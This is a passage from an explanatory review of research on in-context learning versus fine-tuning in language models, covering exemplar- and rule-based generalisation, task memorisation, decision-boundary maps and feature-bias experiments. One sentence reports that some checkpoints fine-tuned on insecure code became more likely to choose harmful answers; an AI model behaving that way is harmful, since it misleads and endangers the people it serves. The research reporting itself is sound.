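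*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tests more broadly whether transformers can learn to find rules in context. Each training prompt used a newly drawn rule, such as a conjunction of some of 28 yes-or-no features. When the rule was a new conjunction, the transformer labelled the last input of a 70-example prompt with 100% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for a nearest-neighbour method, which copies labels from the most similar examples. Transformers trained instead to imitate a nearest-neighbour method also did so with 100% accuracy. The same architecture can thus learn to use rules or exemplars, depending on which its training rewards.

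Some rules were harder, such as one based on whether exactly one of two particular features, out of ten, was present. With 140 examples in the context, the transformer scored 53.7%, close to guessing, although an ordinary network trained on the same number of examples scored 100%. Transformers did learn rules of this kind when Bhattamishra and colleagues began each prompt with the smallest set of examples that only one rule could fit.

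Chan and colleagues gave the partial exposure test to a large language model with 70 billion parameters, to see how a model behaves when its training text wasn't designed to teach one way of sorting shapes. The stimuli were phrases such as "a red triangle", and the labels were invented words such as "hib" and "fep". In one version, red objects of either shape were "hib", a blue square was "fep", and the model had to label a blue triangle. In another, shape rather than colour determined the label. Each example appeared six times, in random order.

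Unlike the synthetic stimuli, words for colours and shapes aren't guaranteed to be equally difficult. Chan and colleagues therefore used a cue conflict as a baseline, in which the model preferred colour. They then measured how much more often it followed each feature when that feature alone explained all the labels. The model followed both colour and shape more often when they were predictive, but less consistently than the small transformer that had learned from weights, which was completely consistent, so its in-context generalisation was partly rule-based.

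A preference for the more frequent label probably did not produce this result. In the first version, two of the three kinds of example were labelled "hib", but the correct label under the rule was "fep". Shape had the same imbalance, which also went against the rule.

A language model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based than the largest, and one with 1 billion was close to purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns and that only larger models pick them up. In their synthetic experiments, in-context learning remained exemplar-based even when they added layers, attention heads or classes of stimulus. Their explanation fits both results, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not vary the language models' training text.

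They also did not test how these language models generalise from their weights, which would have required controlling the training data and retraining the models at large scale. They did not fine-tune the models on the coloured shapes either. Their language-model results therefore show how in-context learning changes with model size, but not whether the same models would behave differently after fine-tuning.

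### Averages that look like rules

The shift in the 70-billion-parameter model could also occur if the model averages the examples that share a label and compares the query with these averages, which psychologists call prototypes. In the coordinates above, the average of AX and AW is $(-1, 0)$. BX is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ from that average and 2 from BW, so it gets BW's label. Under cue conflict, where AW is absent, BX is 2 from both AX and BW, so the two labels tie.

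A prototype learner would therefore move towards the predictive feature, as the language model did, but without selecting it, because averaging a red triangle and a red square blurs the shape and keeps the colour. Repeating BW would make no difference. Chan and colleagues' measure compares rules with stored exemplars and can't distinguish a rule from a prototype.

*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that language models form such averages. The researchers gave models of 1 to 7 billion parameters lists of four words from one category, such as birds or sports. They recorded how the model's internal representation of the last word changed when the other three came before it. They then tried to predict that change from a plain average of the four words' context-free representations, using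 the same linear transformation for every list.

Across most layers, the prediction for new lists reached over 80% of the best score possible for a method that ignores word order. It also worked for categories left out of the fitting. Restricting the transformation to rotating the average made the predictions much worse, and allowing it to be nonlinear did not improve them. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models summarise the examples and amplify features that have generally been useful for finding what words have in common. For instance, knowing that a word names a bird is usually more useful than knowing that its second letter is a vowel.

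Amplifying some features can make a similarity-based learner look rule-based. Suppose a mismatch on the first feature multiplies an example's vote by 0.05, and a mismatch on the second multiplies it by 0.8. When the learner classifies BX, AX then has a vote of 0.05, AW 0.04 and BW 0.8, so BW's label gets 90% of the total vote.

The evidence from word lists doesn't show that this happens with coloured shapes. The lists contained only positive examples of familiar concepts, and the order of the words, which the averages ignore, accounted for much of the change in the representations. A fixed transformation alone also can't explain why a model favours colour after one set of examples and shape after another, though averaging by label could.

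### From inferring tasks to recognising them

How a model uses its context also depends on how many tasks its pretraining included. Researchers who study this usually call a model "generalising" if it infers a new task from the prompt, and "memorising" if it has stored the training tasks in its weights and uses the prompt to identify which one applies. This distinction is separate from the one between rules and exemplars. The transformer that Chan and colleagues trained on changing labels was generalising in this sense, since it handled new labels in every sequence, but its answers to BX were exemplar-based.

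Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate when each solution should appear. Their artificial documents come from $D$ topics, each of which assigns fixed probabilities to a vocabulary of $K$ tokens. Every document contains $T$ tokens from one topic. A model can learn the $D$ topics and use the start of a document to recognise the right one. It can also ignore the topics and count. If token $a$ has appeared $C_a$ times among the first $t$ tokens, the best prediction for a topic never seen before is

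$$P(\text{next token is } a) = \frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32, a token that has appeared three times in ten gets a probability of 4/42, or 9.5%.

Counting is the simpler solution and takes less data to learn. The numbers of training documents at which the two solutions should emerge are roughly

$$N_{\text{counting}} = \frac{K^2}{2TG}, \qquad N_{\text{topics}} = \frac{DK}{T},$$

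where $G$ is the average amount of information that the context carries about the next token. Only the second number grows with the number of topics. If there are enough topics, a model should first learn to count and later switch to recognising the topics it has stored.

Single-layer transformers followed these predictions closely, with no parameters fitted to the results. In one experiment, with 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and documents of 128 tokens, the predicted switch was at around 128 documents. With more data than that, predictions for the training topics kept improving while those for new topics got worse. With only 32 topics and a vocabulary of 64 tokens, the model's predictions for a new topic were worse than assigning every token the same probability.

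Cagnetta and Christensen call the later solution "specialisation" and object to "memorising", because the model stores the topics of the training documents and not the documents themselves. A specialised model still generalises to new documents on those topics, so a test on them would show only improvement.

A related theory tries to explain why models learn to infer new tasks at all, when the best way to reduce errors in training is always to assume that the prompt comes from a training task. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that models learn to do this on the way to memorising the training tasks. For prompts that contain examples of a linear function, they found that the generalising solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, made of its low-degree polynomial terms. A learner that picks up simple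 terms first will therefore generalise for a while, then lose this ability as more complex terms shift its answers towards the nearest training task.

Turnbull and Simon's learners were kernel machines, which predict by a weighted comparison with stored training inputs. The Gaussian processes used as the standard exemplar-based learners in the plane experiment belong to the same family. In Turnbull and Simon's work, though, each stored input is an entire prompt, so a learner that compares whole prompts can learn to infer a new function from the examples inside one. Exemplar-based learning during training therefore doesn't imply exemplar-based answers in context. Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers, and could substantially delay memorisation by changing the statistics of the training tasks without changing their number.

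That last result matters because most earlier work treated the number of tasks as decisive. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a different notion of task diversity. They found that greater diversity led transformers to shift from solutions that worked only within the training distribution of tasks to ones that worked for all linear functions.

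Whether a model must eventually specialise is less settled. Cagnetta and Christensen think the switch is inevitable as the training data grow, unless something limits the model's parameters or its training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the limit appears to be the model's capacity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains (here $K$ counts tasks, not tokens), which are random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When $K$ was below one threshold, the models never learned the best way of handling new chains and went on to memorise the training chains. Between that threshold and a second, higher one, they learned to generalise and later switched to memorising. Above the second, they seemed to generalise indefinitely, probably because they could not encode so many chains.

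The best generalising models had an induction circuit, which found earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what had followed them. The best memorising models pooled information from the whole sequence into a summary that identified the chain, then used it to retrieve that chain's stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race in training between the generalising and memorising circuits. Models generalised through an induction circuit here, but in the ranking task an induction circuit kept the model from going beyond the listed pairs, so finding one in a model doesn't show whether the model will generalise well.

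### Switching during language-model pretraining

All these theories predict an orderly sequence of phases, but the pretraining of full-sized language models looks messier. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo3, an open model whose training data is public. One test is a list of sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by 68 − 60. A model can either calculate the answer, 8, or continue the series.

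The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model answered 81% of these final sums correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on common datasets were stable across pretraining. Similar swings occurred when the examples in the prompt had reversed labels, such as "negative" for favourable film reviews, and the model could either follow the reversed labels or keep to their usual meaning.

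Wen and colleagues describe this as hopping between shallow pattern-matching and real generalisation. But continuing a series is also a rule, and it fits the examples as well as arithmetic does. The swings show that a model's choice between competing solutions is unstable, but not that the model switches from exemplars to rules in Chan and colleagues' sense.

A single further training step left the answers almost unchanged, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them, so the instability was not just step-to-step noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that circuits for the different solutions compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determine which one dominates. In a preliminary experiment, they continued pretraining on data selected to favour either calculation or pattern-matching, and the model's behaviour settled in the intended direction.

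Larger models used the intended solution more often, which agrees with the trend Chan and colleagues found across three sizes. But if the solution a model uses most often can change within 20 billion tokens, a comparison of one checkpoint per size may partly reflect when pretraining stopped.

The checkpoint also affected what models learned from fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same examples of insecure code and then asked them unrelated questions. Some became more likely to choose harmful answers, while others became slightly less likely.

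## What does a pretrained language model do with the same examples in each mode?

Chan and colleagues left open whether one pretrained model would treat the same examples differently in the two modes. The closest matched comparison is the number-pair experiment by Confavreux and colleagues, which used the same examples in the same order in both modes. The task has so few possible inputs that they could test a model on all of them.

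### A line through a grid of numbers

Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, plotted as a point on a grid with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. A straight line divides the grid into two classes. The labels are "Baz" and "Rud", which are rare in ordinary text and have no connection with numbers, so the model can't guess the task from them. The experimenter chooses the angle of the line. At 0° the line is horizontal and only the second number matters, while at 90° only the first does. At 45°, if the line runs through the centre of the grid, the label depends on which number is larger.

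Confavreux and colleagues mainly used Llama3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and gave it up to 200 examples of each class. Each prompt ended with one unlabeled pair. For fine-tuning, they restarted from the original weights each time they changed the number of examples. They then recorded the model's answer for each of the 10,000 pairs.

This design uses the same examples in both modes, but fine-tuning also requires choices, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, that have no counterpart in a prompt. Confavreux and colleagues tried several settings but don't claim to have covered every one that could affect the model's biases.

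The test pairs come from the same distribution as the examples, so they aren't out-of-distribution. Many of them are still diagnostic inputs, because a handful of labelled points is consistent with many rules, both linear and nonlinear. Even 200 examples of each class cover only 4% of the grid.

In both modes, the model labelled its training examples almost perfectly, and its accuracy on the whole grid rose at a similar rate with more examples. When fine-tuned, it gave a higher probability to whichever label it chose.

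### Rows, columns and the diagonal

The full maps of answers show two patterns in the prompted model's behavior, both clearest when there are few examples. First, the model extends labels along rows and columns. If the prompt labels the pair (37, 12) "Baz", the model tends to answer "Baz" for other pairs that begin with 37 or end with 12. This resembles the similarity vote described earlier. Numerical closeness has no effect here, so 38 counts as no more similar to 37 than 90 does.

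The model's other habit is to treat the two numbers as quantities. This pulls its boundary towards the diagonal, as if it were classifying by which number is larger. When the true line is at 30°, the examples don't favour that comparison, so the habit probably comes from pretraining. Confavreux and colleagues still detected both habits with 200 examples of each class, when accuracy had levelled off.

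Extension along rows and columns can affect much of the grid. Twenty random examples occupy about 18 rows and 18 columns, so about a third of all pairs share a row or column with at least one example. With 400 examples, nearly every row and column contains an example.

If these habits are real, some angles should be easier than others, whereas a learner that simply fits a line should find them all about equally hard. Confavreux and colleagues expected the first habit to help at 0° and 90°, and the second at 45°. They tested each angle with 20 random sets of examples, and the prompted model was more accurate at those three angles. They also fitted a straight line to the model's answers. The fitted angle was too large when the true angle was 30° and too small when it was 60°, so both errors were towards 45°.

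The first habit alone can't explain these results, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that a learner copies the label of a random example from the same row or the same column, and that the true line passes through the centre of the grid. At 45°, a row at height $y$ (measured from 0 to 1) has a share $y$ of its points on one side of the line. Two random points in that row have the same label with probability $y^2 + (1-y)^2$, and the average over all rows is

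$$\int_0^1 \left(y^2 + (1-y)^2\right) dy = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The same method gives the other entries in this table.

| Angle of the line | Copying along a row is right | Copying along a column is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 30° | 81% | 56% | 68% |
| 45° | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The angles 60° and 90° mirror 30° and 0°. Copying would make 45° the hardest angle, yet it was one of the easiest for the prompted model, so something else must help there. Comparing the two numbers to see which is larger would explain the result. Testing a line at 135° would be a good way to distinguish copying from comparison, because copying works exactly as well there as at 45°, but the label depends on the sum of the numbers rather than on which is larger.

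The fine-tuned model also did better at 0°, 45° and 90°, but its boundary shifted less toward the diagonal. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakens or alters a model's pretraining biases without removing them, since it starts from the same weights. They found the fine-tuned model's biases harder to characterize. Chan and colleagues' contrast between exemplar-based generalization from context and rule-based generalization from weights doesn't fit this task neatly, because comparing two numbers is a rule, and the model relied on it more in context than after fine-tuning.

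The two habits also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma3, although several of the newer and larger models were less accurate than Llama3-8B and needed more examples. Confavreux and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as well but report only in-context results for the Gemma models. When they replaced the numbers with adjectives ranked from "Abysmal" to "Amazing", Llama3-8B learned much more slowly from its prompt, and both habits were present but weaker. On a harder task, which combined two lines at right angles, the angle made less difference.

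### How much of the map is noise?

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) drew similar maps earlier, in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, for models from 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o. With 128 examples in the prompt, all the models produced maps with patches of one label inside the other's region, even when a straight line could separate the classes. With more examples, two of the models improved in accuracy about as fast as standard classifiers, but the maps stayed patchy.

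Some patches depended on details unrelated to the task. The map changed when Zhao and colleagues swapped the label names, "Foo" and "Bar". It also changed when they stored the model's weights with 4 bits instead of 8, mainly where the model gave each label a probability near 50%. An individual patch is therefore weak evidence of any rule, since the two labels may have been almost equally probable there. The row, column and diagonal patterns are stronger evidence because they correctly predicted which angles would be easier across many sets of examples.

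Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model on the 128 examples, and its map stayed patchy. They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 classification tasks, each presented as a series of examples followed by new points to label. After this training, a model drew smoother boundaries from the examples in its prompt. Training only on tasks with straight boundaries also helped with curved ones and with three or four classes. Fine-tuning on one task's examples stores that task in the weights, whereas training on many prompts changes how the model uses its context, as it did for the small transformers in the partial exposure test.

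### Answering by position in the list

The order of the examples can matter far more than the numbers in them. In some prompts, Confavreux and colleagues alternated the labels, starting with class 1 and ending with class 2 just before the query. With all ten sets of examples, the prompted model answered class 1 to every query, even for pairs that the same prompt had labelled class 2.

Alternation fits the examples as well as the line does. The experiment is therefore a cue conflict between an example's position and its numbers, and the model followed only position. Similarly, in the list of sums that Wen and colleagues used, a model could continue the series of answers instead of calculating. Although the model follows alternation with perfect consistency, it would score only 50% on a grid with equal numbers of both classes, the same as guessing.

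Confavreux and colleagues found that longer repeating patterns, such as 1-2-1-2-1-2-2-1, had a smaller effect on accuracy or no detectable effect. They conclude that a model can select among several procedures in context, including pattern-matching, number comparison and linear classification. The alternation shortcut works only in prompts that list several examples. A model fine-tuned on one pair at a time never has the neighbouring labels in its input, so it can't learn to use them.

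Without such patterns, the evidence on the effect of example order appears mixed. Confavreux and colleagues found that shuffling the examples left the in-context behaviour of Llama3-8B broadly unchanged. Zhao and colleagues shuffled 32 examples five ways for the same model and got a visibly different map each time. The two studies used different prompts and labels, but both results could hold even for one set-up if shuffling changes many individual answers without changing average performance.

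In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) had a model sort sentences into two classes with invented labels. They measured its preference for the correct label as the logarithm of the ratio of that label's probability to the other's. Reordering the examples left the average preference unchanged, but on half of the prompts it changed the ratio by a factor of more than 2.7.

Gao and Gao traced part of this effect to particular attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that retrieve labels favour recent examples, while about two dozen others suppress the most recent label. When they disabled the second group, the model's preference for the correct label nearly tripled on average, but the model also became biased towards whichever label came last.

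The alternation itself must have caused Llama3-8B's behaviour, rather than a bias against the most recent label. Such a bias would favour class 1 after an alternating list, which ends with class 2. But many random lists also end with class 2, and after those the model still classified by the numbers.

### What fine-tuning does to the activations

Confavreux and colleagues also looked inside the model. They recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, at the last token of each of the 10,000 queries. They then measured the similarity between every two queries by the cosine of the angle between their activations,

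$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In the early layers, activations looked alike in the two modes. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had gathered around two opposite directions, one for each class, a pattern called representational collapse. Two pairs with quite different numbers had nearly the same activation direction if they lay on the same side of the line. The prompted model's activations stayed varied in every layer, so they still carried information about the particular pair.

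The model's activations also reflected whether the query pair had already appeared in the prompt. Activations for repeated pairs were more alike, even across classes, than activations for new pairs from a single class. This held with both 10 and 200 examples of each class, wherever in the prompt the pair had appeared. This separate signal for familiar pairs is consistent with the model answering partly by looking up its examples.

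Collapse could have been a side effect of how Confavreux and colleagues fine-tuned the model, so they varied the method. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and training changes only two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA with thin matrices of width 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA reduced the collapse, but the pattern of similarities remained much closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to in-context learning. Freezing the model's last matrix, which turns activations into scores for each token, didn't prevent the collapse, so the collapse doesn't depend on changes to that matrix.

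The result also held in Qwen3-8B, the second fine-tuned model. Its activations collapsed after fine-tuning but not during in-context learning, and LoRA again weakened the effect. The Gemma results cover only in-context learning, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would have the same effect on those models.

Studies of more natural tasks suggest a similar pattern. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared the two modes on question answering. In-context learning organised activations in the first half of the network by meaning, while fine-tuning produced clusters in the second half that better encoded which answer was correct. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways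 activations vary, and found it consistently higher for in-context learning.

### Why collapse may not explain poor extrapolation

Confavreux and colleagues suggest that collapse may explain why fine-tuned models have generalised worse than prompted ones in some other studies. This is plausible because, if the later layers keep little information except the label, less is available when a new input or task requires a feature that didn't matter during training. Confavreux and colleagues also predict that fine-tuning will make transfer to similar tasks harder.

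Their own experiment doesn't show this harm. The two modes had similar accuracy on the grid, and the prompted model, whose activations did not collapse, had the stronger pull towards the diagonal. The poor extrapolation that collapse is supposed to explain was observed in other tasks. Researchers disagree about how general that poor extrapolation is, which is one reason Ghosh and colleagues turned to formal languages.

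The timing of the collapse doesn't settle the matter either. During fine-tuning, the collapse grew as performance improved and kept growing after performance levelled off. The early growth may simply be part of learning a two-way classification. The later growth is more likely to be harmful, and stopping training earlier might avoid it, but Confavreux and colleagues did not test early stopping exhaustively.

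The measurements also cover only the last token. A fine-tuned model may keep details of the two numbers at earlier positions or in earlier layers, where a later task could use them. Confavreux and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and call for experiments that manipulate the representations. One such experiment would reduce the collapse without changing the training examples or the accuracy on familiar inputs, then check whether the answers to diagnostic inputs change.

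*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) comes closest to this. It reports that fine-tuning works better when combined with training that aligns the model's activations with those from in-context learning. Because this training intervenes on the activations, the result makes the hypothesis more credible. But aligning the activations changes much more than how far they collapse, so the improvement could have another cause.

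### Are in-context answers like those of nearest neighbours?

Extending labels along rows and columns looks like partial matching with stored examples. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) tested a related idea on ordinary text in *The Alchemy of Thought*. They gave three language models examples from six datasets, for tasks such as sorting news by topic and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They compared the models' answers with those of two simple classifiers that had the same examples. The classifiers were a nearest-neighbour vote and logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word and draws a linear boundary.

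They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of inputs on which two classifiers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

On AG News, which has four news topics, GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour vote were 89% and 88% accurate with ten examples. Two classifiers this accurate would often agree even if their mistakes were independent, with a kappa of about 0.72 if the four topics were equally common. The actual kappa was 0.87, so the model and the vote tended to make the same mistakes. Ambiguous articles could account for some of this, since they would mislead any classifier.

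Methods with nearly equal accuracy sometimes gave different answers. On a dataset where the task is to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, GPT-4o-mini scored 58% and the vote 59%, but their answers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.09 across the full test sample).

Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that in-context learning is closer to nearest neighbours than to logistic regression. The difference is small, however, and it reverses in places. These are the averages of their kappa values over the six datasets, each with 50 test items:

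| Language model and number of examples | Agreement with nearest neighbours | Agreement with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The comparison is also hard to interpret. Narnoli and Surdeanu filled each prompt with the examples most similar to the test item, so an unweighted vote over these nearest neighbours returns the most common label in the prompt. A language model that merely favoured that label would therefore also agree with the vote. Logistic regression, meanwhile, received word statistics rather than the richer text representations used to select the neighbours. A different linear classifier, or a nonlinear one, might have agreed with the models more, as Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge for the nonlinear case.

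Agreement with both classifiers was weaker when the examples were less relevant to the test item. A human annotator judged relevance, and datasets with more relevant examples tended to show more agreement. The correlation between relevance and agreement was 0.795 for GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour vote with 20 examples. With only six datasets, that is just short of the correlation of about 0.81 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. One dataset, which tests whether models can identify offensive prompts, doesn't fit the pattern well. With a single example, the annotator judged 96% of the examples relevant, yet kappa was only 0.19.

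Narnoli and Surdeanu think language models fall back on knowledge from pretraining when the examples don't help. Given ten examples, GPT-4o-mini classified 92% of film reviews correctly, compared with 72% for the vote, because it could already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones after pretraining. The meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud" rule out that kind of help, but the tendency to compare numbers shows that such labels don't exclude prior knowledge altogether.

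### Looking up an example by one feature

Gao and Gao describe a mechanism that may explain why answers resemble those of nearest neighbours. In the three models they studied, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, each label in the prompt works like an entry in a lookup table. Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of the preceding sentence into the label's activation. When the model reaches the query, heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with these entries and copy the labels that match. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads write the entries and about 90 read them.

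One experiment tested what the entries contain by changing one example's sentence and keeping its label. Substituting a sentence from the other class changed the ratio of the model's probabilities for the two labels by a factor of about 18. Substituting a different sentence from the same class changed it by only about 8%. The model retrieves labels from stored examples, as an exemplar-based learner would, but it matches them by class rather than by overall resemblance. This kind of lookup could produce the same answers as a one-feature rule.

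This lookup works only for features that the model already represents in a suitable form. It never worked for some features, including the third letter of a word and rules about digits, however many examples Gao and Gao gave. When they wrote the missing class information directly into the labels' activations, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The failure with digits makes it doubtful that the same lookup explains how Llama3-8B classified pairs of numbers. Llama3-8B kept improving on that task with well over the dozen or so examples in Gao and Gao's prompts.

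## When two rules fit the examples equally well, which one does the model follow?

When two features both predict every label in a set of examples, Bayes' rule shows what an ideal learner should do. For two candidate rules $h_1$ and $h_2$ and labelled examples $D$,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

When both rules fit perfectly, the first fraction on the right is 1, so an ideal learner ends with the preference it started with. A language model doesn't have to work this way. Its preference may come from pretraining, or from something in the examples that makes one feature stand out, such as the feature's position in the text. A preference from pretraining should persist across different prompts and be hard to change with counterexamples. A preference formed from the examples should appear even for a feature that had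 no connection with the label before the model read the prompt.

### Sentiment, topic and punctuation

Si and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 prompts with 16 examples, eight labelled "1" and eight labelled "0". In one kind of prompt, the "1" texts were favourable film reviews and the "0" texts were unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. They then tested the models on 1,200 texts in which the two features disagreed, and counted how often the answers followed each one. (Subtracting 0.5 from that share gives the feature-level bias defined earlier.)

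They did this for four tasks. In each, they set the feature that the dataset's own labels record against several alternatives, such as length, capital letters or the presence of one word. These are the average shares of answers that followed the standard feature:

| Texts | Standard feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and restaurant reviews | sentiment | 89.3% | 97.3% |
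| Pairs of sentences | whether one implies the other | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Passages with a question | whether the answer is yes | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Online comments | toxicity | 45.8% | 45.9% |

Both models classified by sentiment far more often than by surface features. When sentiment and the final punctuation mark pointed to different labels, davinci, the original model, followed sentiment 98.3% of the time. The figure was 99.1% for text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. On sentence pairs and questions, the two models made opposite choices. For instance, davinci usually classified sentence pairs by genre (88.5%), such as government document or fiction, rather than by whether one sentence implied the other.

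Since the same kind of prompt led the two models to use different features, the examples alone can't explain the choice. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. But the models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

The toxicity results are harder to interpret. An even split may mean that the model has no preference, but a model that gave every comment the same label would also score 50%. The average also hides some differences; davinci followed capital letters rather than toxicity 67.6% of the time.

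### How much can a prompt change the choice?

A user who wants the model to follow the alternative feature can indicate this in several ways. Si and colleagues tried label words that named that feature ("short" and "long" instead of "1" and "0"), an instruction at the start, and a one-sentence explanation after each example. They also replaced half of the examples with counterexamples, in which the features disagreed and the label followed the alternative one. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of answers that followed the alternative feature.

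| Change to the prompt | davinci (46.9% before) | text-davinci-002 (30.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Counterexamples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions worked only in the model trained to follow them. For that model, explanations and label words had a larger average effect than counterexamples, although only the counterexamples provided new evidence about which rule was right.

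The averages hide one failure, in which text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 98% of the time despite counterexamples in the prompt that favoured punctuation. The final punctuation mark predicted all 16 labels in that prompt, while sentiment predicted only eight, no better than chance. Suppose an ideal learner expects one label in ten to be wrong. Each of the eight counterexamples then favours punctuation by 9 to 1, and together they favour it by $9^8$, or about 43 million to 1. The learner would still answer by sentiment only if it had started with odds of more than 43 million to 1 in favour of sentiment.

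It seems more likely that the model never treated punctuation as a possible rule. When the same number of counterexamples supported topic, it followed topic 99.3% of the time, so it could abandon sentiment for another meaningful property of the text. Label words also had an uneven effect on the sentence pairs. They raised the share of answers following the government–fiction distinction from 28.7% to 95.5%, but slightly lowered the share following word overlap between the sentences. Si and colleagues suspect that models have difficulty recognising features like overlap, but that explanation is less convincing for an exclamation mark at the end of a review.

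These results are strong evidence that the model had a preference before it was given the prompt. They don't show where in training the preference arose, and Si and colleagues say they have no settled explanation.

### Grammar against word order

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* tests whether models learn a rule of grammar or a rule about word order when the examples fit both. The researchers gave ten models up to eight examples of statements turned into questions, such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", which becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" From these examples, a model could learn to move either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary to the front. The rules give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The correct question begins with "Haven't", but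 a model that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Have".

In a second task, models had to change verbs from past to present tense. The nouns in each training sentence were all singular or all plural, so agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the nearest noun gave the same verb. The test used sentences such as "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", where only agreement with "yak" gives the right verb, "entertains".

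Eight of the models did well on new sentences like the examples, but they varied widely when the two rules disagreed. Size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions, and code-davinci-002 beat all the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. CodeLlama and code-davinci-002 were both pretrained on a lot of computer code, which is full of nested structures and long-range dependencies. Training on code may therefore help a model learn that sentences also have structure.

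CodeLlama is a good test of this idea because its developers trained Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens of code to make it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code training, though, because the CodeLlama version also had instruction training and the researchers ran Llama 2 with its weights compressed to 4 bits. They also report a preliminary finding that text-davinci-003 generalised worse than related models that had learned from human demonstrations. It was the only GPT-3.5 model in the comparison known to have had reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

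Most of the errors on questions came from moving whichever auxiliary was affirmative. Given "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak", a model would begin its question with "Has" instead of "Hasn't". The examples could not have taught this preference, because half of their verbs were negative. The researchers suggest that it arises because affirmative forms are more common in ordinary text, especially at the start of a question.

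This third rule also makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that always moves the affirmative auxiliary gets "The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak" right without analyzing its grammar. If the negative verb came first in half of the test sentences, the model would score 50%. In the tense task, by contrast, most errors came from agreement with the nearest noun, a rule that did fit the examples.

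Asking a model to reason before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, did not reliably help. The researchers wrote worked examples that identified the subject and main verb, either in words or as Python code. In the question task, these examples tended to raise accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence but not on sentences where the rules disagreed. In the tense task, reasoning in words lowered accuracy on both, while reasoning in code lowered it only where the rules disagreed.

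Code-davinci-002 also depended on the names of variables in the code. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 76% when invented words replaced names such as "main_subject", while GPT-4's fell only from 97% to 96%. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose word-matching shortcuts, reasoning in words lowered eight of the ten models' scores on the pairs where such a shortcut gives the wrong answer. GPT-4's score fell from 64% to 58%, and code-davinci-002's fell from 81% to 59%.

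### Shortcuts planted in the examples

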